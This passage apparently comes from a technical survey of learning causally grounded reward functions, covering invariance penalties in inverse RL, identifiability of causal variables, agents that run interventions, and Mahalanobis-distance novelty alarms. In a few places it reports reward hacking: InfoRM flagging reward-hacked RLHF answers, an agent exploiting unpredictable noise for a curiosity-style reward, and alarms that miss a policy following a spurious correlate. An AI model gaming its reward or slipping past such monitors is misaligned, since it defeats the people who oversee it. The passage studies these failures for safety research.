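*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies the IRMv1 penalty to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. The paper treats each expert as an environment. All the experts pursue the same task, but each has its own preferences, such as a favorite route. If we pool their demonstrations, the learned reward may favor one route just because it appears in most of the data.

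The target in this setting is a label O, which is 1 if a step is of expert quality. The model assumes that P(O = 1 | state, action) is proportional to exp(reward), and that this relation is the same for every expert. In the simpler of two algorithms, the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of learned features φ. The penalty for expert e then has a closed form:

‖ average of φ in expert e's trajectories − average of φ in the trajectories the learned reward predicts ‖²

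The penalty can be zero for every expert only if their average features are the same, so the method has the same weakness as matching distributions. Suppose one expert values speed and collects two coins per level, while another is thorough and collects five. Both want coins, but the average number differs, so the method penalizes features that encode the number of coins. It finds what the experts' behavior has in common, which may leave out a cause of reward and may include a habit they all share.

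Ovinnikov and colleagues first tried the penalty in a grid where the agent has to go from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of experts took different paths, and one group supplied most of the demonstrations. (The paper gives the group sizes as 40, 10 and 1 in its text and as 400, 25 and 3 in a caption.) The reward learned without the penalty overfitted to the demonstrations, while the reward learned with it reflected the different paths. They compared the reward maps visually and did not measure how well an agent performed in this experiment.

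For the second experiment, the researchers recorded ten demonstrations for each of five simulated robots, adding random noise to some actions to vary them. They learned a reward from these demonstrations using AIRL, which, like GAIL, trains a network to distinguish the expert's behavior from the policy's. They then changed the robot's physics and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The table shows the true reward those policies earned after a change in body mass, averaged over five training runs. The smoothness penalty is a general remedy for overfitting that doesn't compare experts.

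| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Walker2d | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

The invariance penalty did better than no penalty on every robot. On Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, however, the smoothness penalty provided most or all of the gain, so ordinary overfitting was probably much of the problem there. With two other learning methods, the invariance penalty had the highest average on all five robots, sometimes by a wide margin. With one of these methods, it averaged 2,520 on Walker2d, compared with 917 for the smoothness penalty.

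These gains are hard to credit to the removal of spurious correlates. The researchers didn't plant a correlate whose influence they could measure, and the experts differed mainly by random noise. They also chose λ separately for each robot and acknowledge that the best value depends strongly on the task. A developer who is learning a reward because they don't know the true one can't use the true one to choose λ.

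### One training condition and missing rewards

CoinRun gives IRM no useful environments to compare, because the coin lay at the end of every training level. Dividing the levels at random doesn't create different environments, because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, both halves have the same distribution. Dividing them by difficulty would create groups that differ, but the coin and the wall would still appear together in both, so the wall would predict reward as consistently as the coin.

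Some divisions can even make a true cause such as X₁ look non-invariant. If we split the three-variable data into high and low values of Y, the average Y for a given X₁ is higher in one half than in the other. The environments have to reflect real differences in how the data arose, and someone has to record which environment each example came from.

A developer could add an environment with moved coins, and the wall would fail the test. But Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement from ordinary training with moved coins in just 2% of levels. IRM has one advantage when such levels are rare. Its objective adds up the average error of each environment, so 20 levels with moved coins count as much as 980 ordinary ones. Giving the rare levels more weight in ordinary training would have the same effect.

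After deployment, comparison is harder because the new data often come without rewards. Invariance means that the average reward for given features stays the same across environments, so features alone can't confirm it. If collecting the coin starts to subtract 10 points, the levels look the same as before, and no amount of unlabelled data from them reveals the change. If the coins are scattered, the levels do look different, but the images don't show whether reward now depends on reaching the coin or the wall.

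A few rewards can be enough to find out. With scattered coins, 48% of episodes include either the coin or the wall but not both, so five random episodes with known rewards have a 96% chance of including at least one that separates the two rules. More labels are needed if the target is noisy, as in Colored MNIST, where one label in four contradicts the digit even when nothing has changed. In a game, the reward function can supply these labels automatically as long as it still runs, but for a chatbot, each one requires a person's judgment.

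## When causal variables can be recovered from observations

A learner can compare environments only in terms of some set of variables. The log of the coin game has one column for the coin and one for the wall, and ReCCoVER needed features such as the taxi's destination. An agent that looks at a screen gets only pixels, so it must first recover variables such as the coin's position and then find out which of them are causal parents of reward.

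Research on the first task is called causal representation learning, and research on the second is called causal discovery, which usually takes the variables as given. Solving one task doesn't solve the other. Someone with a perfect list of the objects on the screen would still need to find out which of them brings the reward. Even a perfect test for causes is of little use if every variable mixes the coin with the wall.

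### What counts as recovering a variable

Suppose hidden variables Z*₁, …, Z*_D generate each image, and a network computes numbers Z₁, …, Z_D from it. Images don't come with names, an order or units for the hidden variables, so some ambiguity is unavoidable. A model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions fix the hidden variables up to a stated, harmless ambiguity. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, give two versions. In component-wise identifiability, each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true variable:

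Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j))

Here π is a permutation, which reorders the variables, and ψ_j changes the scale. In linear models, ψ_j only multiplies by a constant, such as the factor between meters and feet, so the variables are identified up to permutation and rescaling.

Block-level identifiability is weaker. It means that each learned group of variables is an invertible function of one true group, so variables may be mixed within a group but not across groups.

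Recovering variables in blocks is enough to separate the parents of reward from everything else, provided that no block contains both a parent and a non-parent. Suppose reward depends on the coin's horizontal and vertical distance from the agent, but not on the distance to the wall. A block can mix the two coin distances, because a reward model can take the whole block as input and learn to use it. But if a block mixes a coin distance with the wall distance, the parent can't be separated from the non-parent. The methods below risk this because they form blocks according to what changes in the data, which may not match what matters for reward. Component-wise recovery avoids the risk, and an agent that adapts by re-estimating only the variable that changed also needs it.

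### Two independent variables and a rotation

Passive data can leave even two variables undetermined. Let Z₁ be the distance to the coin and Z₂ the shade of the wall, and suppose the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

U₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2

U₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

U₁ and U₂ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. The pair (U₁, U₂) therefore has the same distribution as (Z₁, Z₂). The data form a round cloud, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees, or any other angle, doesn't change its shape.

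Any rule that draws an image from Z₁ and Z₂ has a counterpart that converts U₁ and U₂ back to Z₁ and Z₂, then draws the same image. The two rules can't be told apart from images alone, however many there are, but the choice between them matters for reward. If reward equals Z₁, the wall's shade has no effect on it. Written in terms of U₁ and U₂, the same reward equals (U₁ + U₂)/√2, so both variables look like parents of reward, and repainting the wall changes both.

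Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions preserve the joint distribution but make every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. The variables don't have to be normal, because we can convert each one to a normal variable through its percentiles, rotate, and convert back.

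Restricting how the variables combine can remove the ambiguity. Two independent uniform variables fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. Near a corner of the diamond, one coordinate is extreme and the other must be close to zero, so the rotated variables are no longer independent. Independent component analysis uses this kind of dependence to find the right axes when the observations are a linear mixture of independent variables that aren't normally distributed. However, images aren't linear mixtures of positions and colors, and with an unrestricted non-linear mixture, the percentile construction works again and the ambiguity returns.

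The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right solution. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true variables. De Haan and colleagues used an autoencoder to turn Atari frames into variables, and it wasn't guaranteed to separate the true ones either.

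### Interventions, pairs and sequences

Data from a second environment can distinguish the original variables from the rotated ones. Suppose the coins lie farther away in the second environment, so the mean of Z₁ is 1 instead of 0, while Z₂ is distributed as before. In the rotated coordinates, both means shift by 0.71. A learner that assumes only one hidden variable changed can therefore reject U₁ and U₂.

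Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, express this kind of argument through the log-ratio of the hidden variables' densities in two conditions. Here it is

log p(z | second) − log p(z | first) = z₁ − 1/2

Any rival set of variables that fits both environments must give each image the same ratio. If only one of the rival variables changed, the ratio depends only on that variable, so that variable must be a function of z₁.

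One changed variable is no longer enough if the hidden variables may influence each other. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give a small example. The learner observes X₁ and X₂, and the truth is

Z₁ = −Z₂ + noise

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂

X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

where Z₂ and the noise are independent, normal and have variance 1. An intervention then lowers the variance of Z₂ to 1/4. A rival model has two independent variables V₁ and V₂, with

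X₁ = −2V₁ + 4V₂

X₂ = 2V₁ − 3V₂

In both models, X₁ and X₂ have variances of 20 and 13 and a covariance of −16 before the intervention, and variances of 8 and 6.25 and a covariance of −7 after it. The models agree because V₂ = Z₂ and V₁ = Z₁ + Z₂. The intervention identified Z₂, but the learner could still add some of Z₂ to the other variable. A reward that depends only on Z₁ would then seem to depend on both V₁ and V₂, because Z₁ = V₁ − V₂.

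Intervening on Z₁ distinguishes the two models. If we replace Z₁ with fresh noise of variance 1, its dependence on Z₂ disappears and X₁ has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. In the rival model, intervening on V₁ doesn't change the term 4V₂, so the variance of X₁ can't fall below 16.

Squires and colleagues prove that this generalizes to any number of hidden variables, as long as the variables depend linearly on their causes and the observations are an invertible linear mixture of them. With passive data and one perfect intervention on each hidden variable, the learner can recover the causal graph and, up to order and scale, the variables themselves. If even one variable lacks an intervention, different models can produce the same data. A perfect intervention removes the variable's dependence on its parents but may leave it random, so it is less strict than do(X = x).

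The learner doesn't have to know which variable each intervention affected. The method compares the inverse covariance matrices of the observations with and without the intervention. Changing one mechanism alters only one of the underlying equations, so the difference between the matrices has rank at most 2, and it indicates which variable was affected. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the result to cases with more hidden variables than observed ones.

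Soft interventions change how a variable depends on its parents without removing that dependence, and they reveal less than interventions that remove it. In the linear setting, a learner with one soft intervention per variable can determine only which variables are ancestors of which. If reward were one of the variables, the learner couldn't distinguish a direct cause of reward, such as the opened chest, from an indirect one, such as the key that opened it.

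Paired observations show the same situation before and after an intervention, with other random influences unchanged. If someone moves the coin in a saved level and redraws the frame, any number that changes must depend on the coin or on something the coin affects. In the rotation example, moving the coin by one unit changes Z₁ but not Z₂, while U₁ and U₂ both change by 0.71. A learner that looks for a representation in which few variables change at a time would therefore choose the Zs. A simulator can easily supply paired observations, but Squires and colleagues consider unpaired data more realistic in fields such as biology, and give the example of cells exposed to different small molecules.

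*CITRIS* (2022) describes a method that learns from a sequence of observations, such as video. A label at each step records which variables were just intervened on. The method assumes that every variable depends only on the previous step, that these dependencies stay the same over time, and that variables don't affect one another within a step. The interventions may be soft, but for each pair of variables, the data must include interventions that target one and not the other, because two variables that always change together could be one variable.

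Even then, according to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the guarantee covers only the parts of each variable that respond to the interventions, which *CITRIS* calls minimal causal variables. If the interventions move the coin but never affect how it spins, the method needn't assign the spin to the coin.

CITRIS assumes that causal variables do not affect each other within a time step. Games can break this assumption, because touching a coin may make it disappear before the next frame. Kaddour and colleagues point out that CITRIS then fails to find the causal graph. Its successor, iCITRIS, allows effects within a step but requires perfect interventions.

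### General environments and discrete variables

It is hard to label which hidden variable each intervention changed before knowing what the hidden variables are. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require these labels. The environments may differ through soft or perfect interventions on one or several variables at once, with unknown targets, and the observations may be any smooth, invertible function of the hidden variables. However, the paper assumes that each hidden variable is a function of its parents plus normally distributed noise, and that these functions aren't all linear. It also assumes that the causal graph is the same in every environment and that the mechanisms change enough between environments.

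The proof finds a variable without children, removes it and repeats. If Zᵢ has no children, it appears in the log-density only in the term

−(zᵢ − f(parents))² / (2σ²)

The second derivative of this term with respect to zᵢ is the constant −1/σ², so its derivative with respect to any variable is zero. This property shows that Zᵢ has no children. Its parents are the variables that remain associated with it after conditioning on all the others.

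The learner recovers the whole graph, but each learned variable may still be mixed with its "surrounding parents", meaning the parents it shares with every one of its children. If a variable has no children, all its parents qualify. Suppose a level's length influences the positions of the coin and the wall, with some randomness in each. The learned coin variable may then mix the coin's position with the level's length. To predict a reward that depends only on the coin's position, the learner would have to use the level's length to undo the mixture, so the length would look like a parent of reward.

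The result also requires many environments. With n hidden variables, the minimum is

3n + 3 × edges + triangles − 2 × childless variables + 1

where edges and triangles are counted in an undirected version of the graph that also links any two parents of the same child. For a chain of three variables, that comes to 14 environments, compared with 4 in the linear result of Squires and colleagues. For a chain of ten, it is 56 compared with 11.

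Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, need only one environment and no interventions. Their hidden variables take a few distinct values, such as yes and no, which rules out gradual rotations. For K yes-or-no variables, there are 2ᴷ combinations, and rival descriptions can only relabel them. The remaining assumptions exclude the harmful relabelings:

- Each hidden variable affects at least three observed variables, in a pattern that lets the learner tell the hidden variables apart.
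- The set of observed variables that one hidden variable affects never contains the whole set that another affects.
- An observed variable tends to be higher when all the hidden variables that affect it are present than when any of them is missing.
- Every combination of the hidden variables has some chance of occurring.

To illustrate the second assumption, suppose some pixels depend only on whether there is a coin, and others only on whether there is a wall. A rival description keeps "coin" but replaces "wall" with "exactly one of the two is present". The wall pixels now depend on both of the rival variables, while the coin pixels still depend only on "coin". The assumption rules out this description because "coin" affects every pixel the new variable affects, and the coin pixels as well.

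Zhang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the data determine the hidden variables up to relabeling for all but a negligible set of parameter values. The data determine the causal graph only up to Markov equivalence, so the direction of some edges may remain unknown.

The last assumption fails in CoinRun's training levels, where the coin is always at the end of the level. Moving objects also cause problems. A coin that can appear anywhere on the screen can affect every pixel, so the set of pixels it affects contains every other variable's set.

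### How far the tests on images have gone

Ng and colleagues tested their method on three simulated variables, with two different graphs and a small network as the mixing function. The learned variables matched the true ones as the theorem predicts, but the experiment involved no images. Zhang and colleagues went further, reporting interpretable variables and graphs from educational tests and synthetic images, but they did not test their method on realistic scenes.

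Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods on CausalVerse, a set of realistic-looking synthetic images and videos with known hidden variables. One scene, a ball on a slope, has seven hidden variables, while the robotics videos have 57. They kept each method's causal assumptions fixed and varied only what the network had to predict. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single learned variables match single true ones, and R² is the share of variation explained. The table shows three of the six training objectives.

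| Training objective | Ball, MCC | Ball, R² | Robotics, MCC | Robotics, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the input (the methods' default) | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Contrastive learning (match related views or moments) | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Fill in hidden parts | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

Contrastive learning gave the best results in both settings, but an MCC of 0.62 is far from recovery. If R² measures, as it usually does, how well all the learned numbers together predict each true variable, then the gap between R² and MCC means that the networks kept most of the information but mixed the variables. The 45-degree rotation mixes the variables without losing any information, so its MCC is 0.71 while its R² is 1.

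CITRIS has done well on several visually complex synthetic datasets. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested it on data from a real physical system and on a synthetic version of the same data. CITRIS failed to recover the true variables from either, and the reason "remains elusive". Because it failed even on the synthetic version, camera noise and other imperfections of real data can't be the whole explanation.

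Identifiability also describes what unlimited data would determine, so a trained network may still fail to recover an identifiable variable. In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained a network on 39,600 passive examples, in which a yes-or-no variable B always matched its cause A, and 400 in which an intervention set B at random. The network identified A correctly in 99.97% of new passive examples but only 58.56% of new interventional ones. Always answering "yes" would have done about as well on the interventional examples, since A is "yes" 60% of the time.

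B was easier to read from the input than A, so the network used B as a shortcut. Giving the interventional examples as much weight as the passive ones raised accuracy under intervention to 68.65% but lowered accuracy on passive data to 93.24%. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough for a large improvement, but here having 1% interventional examples was not enough, even with extra weight. Sreekumar and Boddeti's method also penalizes statistical dependence between the features for A and B in the interventional examples, which requires knowing the causal graph.

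### Which of the variables are parents

Even once the variables are known, more data of the same kind may not complete the second task either. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, calls a causal quantity identified if every model in the class under consideration that fits the observed distribution gives it the same value. One of his examples is a chain X → Y → W with linear effects b and c and normal noise. The same data also fit X ← Y → W and X ← Y ← W. Raising X by one unit changes W by bc in the chain, but does not change W in the other two graphs.

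Further assumptions, such as non-normal noise or equal noise variance in every variable, can settle the causal direction. The equal-variance assumption depends on the units, so converting one variable from meters to feet can invalidate it. For reward, the order of events also helps, since a reward can't cause the agent's earlier contact with a coin. We need to find only the parents of reward, not the rest of the graph.

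A test for variables that add no information once the others are known can't show whether the coin or the wall causes the reward in the log of 1,000 episodes, because the two never differ there. This is true even if all the candidate causes are recorded and precede the reward. To tell them apart, someone has to produce an episode in which the coin and the wall differ.

### An agent that designs its own experiments

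In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) let the agent produce such episodes. Their KeyChest environment is a grid with food, keys, chests, and a button that switches a lamp. The agent's health falls at every step, and the episode ends when health reaches zero. Eating food restores health. Opening a chest uses up a key and brings a reward. The lamp has no effect on reward.

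In two of the three layouts, the agent usually picks up a key before it eats, so a causal model may conclude that keys improve health. To find the mistake, the agent has to open a chest, which removes the key, and then eat. The method repeats a cycle:

1. The agent plays, at first with random actions, and records the features at each step.
2. A linear model learns to predict each feature from all the features one step earlier. A penalty pushes small weights toward zero, and the large weights that remain become the arrows of a causal graph.
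3. From this graph, the method computes an intervention reward, which pays the agent for reaching situations that could refute the model.
4. The agent trains on that reward, using PPO.
5. The new episodes join the old ones, and the model learns from all of them.

Volodin and colleagues compare three intervention rewards:

| Design | Reward | What it could mean in KeyChest |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | fᵢ − fⱼ, if the model claims that feature i raises feature j | Hold keys while health is low |
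| Node | −\|fᵢ − x\| plus a share of the previous reward | Hold no keys, but otherwise play as before |
| Loss | The model's squared prediction error | Find any situation that the model predicts badly |

A single meal without a key may not be enough to correct the model, because the environment is noisy and sometimes shows food where there is none. Suppose the model can use only one predictor of better health, and "food here" is wrong 10% of the time. The alternative, "food here and a key in hand", is wrong only when the agent eats without a key, so it has the lower error as long as fewer than 10% of meals happen that way. If eating without a key requires ten particular actions in a row, each with a chance of one half, an agent acting at random will succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

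Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same obstacle in policies that pursue a proxy. Volodin and colleagues therefore define the correct graph as the one with the smallest error under the worst policy:

G* = argmin over G of max over π of L_π(G)

Under the policy that always eats without a key, the key rule is always wrong and the food rule is wrong 10% of the time, so this definition selects food. Random play is also provably enough, given sufficient time, if some causal graph fits the environment perfectly. Experiments matter when noise or a limited model makes a perfect fit impossible.

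In a 5-by-5 layout with randomly placed objects, both random play and training on the ordinary reward led to the correct graph. In the other two layouts, they almost never did. With interventions, the method found the correct graph more often. On the fixed map, the Loss design did best. For both Loss and Edge, the typical number of episodes needed fell as interventions rose from 0 to 20. In the 10-by-10 layout, no run without interventions found the correct graph.

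Each setting had only ten runs, and the paper shows most results as histograms, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The Edge and Node designs require choosing the right arrow or feature to test, and they stopped producing good policies as the environment grew. The Loss design avoids that choice, but an agent could also collect the Loss reward by seeking out noise that no model can predict.

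The method performs only the second of the two tasks. A hand-written function turned each observation into features such as the number of keys, and the researchers added combinations such as "food and keys > 0" so that a linear model would be enough. They therefore supplied both the true cause and the misleading feature before the agent began acting. They left learning the features from the screen for future work.

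### Experiments an agent can't or shouldn't run

The KeyChest agent could test its model because its actions could separate keys from food. The CoinRun agent can't move the coin, so only the designer can run the experiment it needs, however curious the agent is. An agent also can't test the reward mechanism in deployment if nobody issues rewards there.

An agent can rarely change one variable without changing others. To get rid of a key, it has to walk to a chest and open it, which also changes its position, its health and its reward. The theorem of Squires and colleagues, however, assumes that each intervention alters a single mechanism. Ng and colleagues allow several mechanisms to change at once, but their result requires many more environments.

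Other experiments are possible but dangerous. In KeyChest, the agent earns the Edge reward for the arrow from keys to health by holding keys while it starves. It loses only one episode in a simulated grid, but a robot that drains its battery or a medical system that withholds a treatment to test a causal arrow could do lasting harm. For a chatbot, separating accuracy from length means writing answers that are wrong but just as long, which are safe to show to paid raters but not to users who rely on them.

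Whether an experiment is safe can depend on the answer it is meant to find. The self-driving car from California could test whether blue skies matter by accelerating on a dry, clear road under a grey sky. We know this is harmless because we know the sky doesn't matter, but a car that treated blue skies as the cause of safe acceleration would predict a crash. It might choose to accelerate on an icy road on a sunny day instead.

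A simulator removes the danger, but it can only reveal causes that its builders included. If they left out ice, the car could accelerate under every kind of sky without learning that the state of the road matters.

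## Whether to measure novelty in estimated causal variables

A developer with even an imperfect estimate of the causes of reward could use it to build a novelty alarm. The alarms in CoinRun and in the photographic benchmarks measured novelty in pixels, in a network's features or in its outputs, where a repainted wall can register as more novel than a missing coin. An alarm that measures only the causes of reward would not react to the paint. But it would also miss cases where a cause and a correlate stop occurring together while the cause itself looks ordinary, which is a serious gap when the policy follows the correlate.

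### One cause among a hundred nuisance features

The squared Mahalanobis distance, which the Mahalanobis detector applied to photographs, measures how far a state lies from the training data:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of feature values and μ is the list of their training means. The matrix Σ holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. If the features are independent, D² is the sum of their squared deviations, with each deviation measured in units of that feature's standard deviation. For k normally distributed features, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with mean k and standard deviation √(2k). This distribution gives a threshold that only 5% of training states exceed.

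Suppose a state consists of one cause of reward and 100 nuisance features, which don't affect reward, and all 101 are independent and standard normal. In training, the average distance is 101, with a standard deviation of 14.2, and the 95% threshold is 125.5. Now suppose the agent meets a state in which the cause is 4. Only about one training state in 16,000 has a cause that extreme, but the expected distance rises to just 116, and the alarm misses about three in four such states. An alarm on the cause alone would always go off, because the distance would be 16 and the threshold 3.84.

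Measuring distance on the full set of features also produces false alarms. If the mean of every nuisance feature moves from 0 to 1, perhaps because the camera has become brighter, the expected distance rises by 100 and nearly every state exceeds the threshold. The reward and the distance on the cause alone stay the same.

Both problems get worse as the number of nuisance features grows. For the alarm to have a 50% chance of going off, the cause has to reach about 5.1 with 100 nuisance features and about 15 with 10,000.

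Part of the trouble, though, comes from summing the deviations of all the features rather than from not knowing which features are causes. A developer could test each of the 101 features separately and divide the 5% false-alarm rate among the tests. The threshold for each feature's squared deviation would then be about 12.1, so a cause with a deviation of 4 (16 when squared) would set off the alarm even if nobody knew which feature was the cause. The brighter camera would still set it off in about half of all states. This approach works only if some feature isolates the cause, and no pixel does.

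Some evidence from language models suggests that a narrower space helps. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measure the distance inside InfoRM, the reward model that compresses its input and keeps mainly what predicts people's preferences. They compute μ and Σ from a language model's answers before reinforcement learning, then flag an answer from after training if a distance at least that large has a probability below 1% under the chi-squared distribution. GPT-4 separately labelled answers as reward hacking if they were overcautious, off target or repetitive. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers it labelled as reward hacking had much larger distances than normal ones. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to reward hacking.

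InfoRM's compression keeps features that predict preference, but these may not cause it, so measuring distance in the compressed space does not yet test causal variables. The compression could keep a spurious correlate such as length and lose a real cause. InfoRM's policy often neglected the answer format in mathematics, and if the compression lost that feature, a distance computed in the compressed space would have missed the fault as well.

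### Minus one and plus one

Now take a cause and a correlate, each standard normal, with a correlation of 0.99 in training. The agent meets a state where the cause is −1 and the correlate is +1. Each value is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the combination is extraordinary. The joint distance splits into two parts:

D²(cause, correlate) = D²(cause) + D²(correlate given cause) = 1 + 199 = 200

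The second part is so large because, when the cause is −1, the expected correlate is −0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so a correlate of +1 is 14 standard deviations away. The threshold for two features is 5.99. An alarm based on the cause alone gives a score of 1 and does not go off.

Whether the alarm's silence does harm depends on what the alarm has to protect. The reward function is still valid. A reward model that relies only on the cause is also safe, because its training data included many values of the cause near −1. But a policy that follows the correlate will act as if the cause were +1. In CoinRun, the policy would run to the wall while the alarm detected nothing unusual about the coin.

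Weaker correlations are harder to monitor. For these two values, the joint distance is 2/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.9 it is only 20. The 100 nuisance features bring the expected total to 120, below the threshold of about 127, so the alarm misses more than two-thirds of such states. The developer therefore has reason to drop the nuisance features but keep the correlate, and has to tell them apart.

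Discarding whatever seems irrelevant to the task can be costly even when nothing decouples. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the distance as a sum over principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the training data vary:

D² = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

where yᵢ is the deviation along direction i and λᵢ is the training variance in that direction. A direction that hardly varied in training has a small λᵢ and therefore a large influence. They examined a network with 512 features that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The first nine components were enough to classify 94.1% of images correctly, as many as all 512. The other 503 managed only 20.5%, where guessing gives 10%.

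The ranking reversed for detecting novel images. When the researchers measured distance from the nearest class mean and used photographs of house numbers as the novel images, the 503 components had an AUROC of 94.05%, compared with 88.09% for the first nine and 93.92% for all of them. Keeping only the components that mattered for the label would therefore have produced a worse detector. The experiment tested relevance to classification rather than causation, and house numbers are an easy kind of novelty to detect. Still, the result counts against the assumption that features irrelevant to classification are useless for detecting novelty.

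### Lava, and a parent that never varied

Some causes of reward can't appear in any estimate from the training data. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example. A designer writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. Her training map contains no lava, so she never thinks of it, but the robot later encounters some.

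Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Let w be a list of weights, one per type of terrain. The probability that w is what the designer intended is

P(w | written reward, training map) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) P(w) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ counts how often a robot that follows the written reward visits each terrain on the training map, β measures how reliable the designer is, P(w) is the prior and Z(w) is a normalizing term. The lava entry is zero in φ̃ and for every other route on that map, so changing the weight on lava changes only the prior in the formula. No amount of training on such maps can show whether lava is deadly, harmless or excellent.

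A method that estimates causal parents has the same difficulty. Lava is a parent of the reward the designer intended, but it never varied in the data, so the method could not detect the relation. The estimated parents therefore omit lava, and an alarm that monitors them does not go off when the robot reaches it.

An alarm on all features might detect lava, depending on how it handles zero variance. A feature that indicates lava was always 0 in training, so its variance λ is zero and the formula divides by zero. One common fix adds a small amount, say 0.01, to every variance, so the first lava cell contributes 1/0.01 = 100 to the distance. Another common fix, the pseudo-inverse, skips every direction with zero variance, so lava contributes nothing.

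Keeping all the constant features in the alarm is safer, but it causes false alarms. The end wall was always grey in training, so a green wall is as unprecedented as lava. The training data don't show that lava matters and wall colour doesn't, so somebody has to supply that knowledge or accept the false alarms.

Ordinary estimation errors do less harm in one direction than in the other. The table again sets the cause at 4 and varies what the developer monitors.

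| Monitored features | 95% threshold | Expected score | Such states flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause | 3.84 | 16 | 100% |
| The cause and 10 nuisance features | 19.7 | 26 | 96% |
| The cause and 100 nuisance features | 125.5 | 116 | 24% |
| 10 nuisance features without the cause | 18.3 | 10 | 5% |

Including ten superfluous features barely affects the alarm, but leaving out the one cause makes it fire only at its false-alarm rate. So a developer who is unsure about a feature should include it, at least until the list becomes long.

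The worst error is to mistake the correlate for the cause. An alarm that monitors the wall instead of the coin will miss a moved coin. This mistake is likely to come from the same data that taught the policy to run to the wall, so the alarm fails in exactly the cases where the policy does. Because of the limits on identifiability, an estimated variable may also combine the coin and the wall, so that repainting the wall looks like a change in a cause.

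### Two agents with causal variables

Research on agents has used causal variables mainly to adapt policies or to make them robust, which is not the same as raising an alarm. CSR, which Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, introduced, comes closest. It learns a world model, a network that predicts the agent's next observation and reward from a set of hidden variables. Learned masks mark which of these variables affect the observation, the reward and one another. When the agent moves to a new task, CSR proceeds in three steps:

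1. It keeps the model fixed except for a few change factors, which can stand for a new gravity or a new background color, and fits those to episodes from the new task.
2. It compares the squared error of the predicted observations with the final error on the original task. If the new error is lower, CSR keeps its variables and its policy and just uses the new factors.
3. If the error is still too high, CSR adds hidden variables, trains them and adjusts the policy. A penalty meanwhile removes connections that the model doesn't need.

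Yang and colleagues tested this on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and earns a point per step, up to 500. They first changed the gravity and the mass of the cart, then added friction that varied over time, and finally allowed new strengths of push. CSR scored 500 on every task, while the best alternative scored 468, 410 and 408 on the three changed tasks. In CoinRun, they trained on easy levels and moved to harder ones with new enemies. CSR always added variables there, and its reconstructed images showed the new enemies, unlike those of other methods. New variables often raised the prediction error tenfold or more.

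That is good evidence that prediction error can help an agent decide how to adapt. We can't infer much about alarms from it, because CSR makes the decision once per task, after collecting episodes and training for up to 250,000 steps in CoinRun. An alarm has to classify single states as they arrive, and the paper doesn't report how often the error would miss a harmful state or flag a harmless one.

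The error also measures how well the model predicts the picture, not the reward, so it can't reveal a change in the reward mechanism alone. Moving the coin does change the picture, but a 4-by-4-pixel coin covers only 0.4% of a 64-by-64 image, so a model could predict it badly with little effect on the average error. CSR's variables also include whatever affects the picture, including the wall, so its results don't show what happens when a developer monitors only the causes of reward.

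The CartPole test by da Costa Cunha and colleagues separates relevant from irrelevant features by hand. Four features describe the cart and the pole. The researchers added eight that indicated the best action during training but were noise in the test. One policy received only the original four features, and the other received all 12.

| Pole | Four features, training | Four features, test | All 12, training | All 12, test |
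|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 500 | 416 | 15 |
| Twice as long | 487 | 487 | 460 | 23 |
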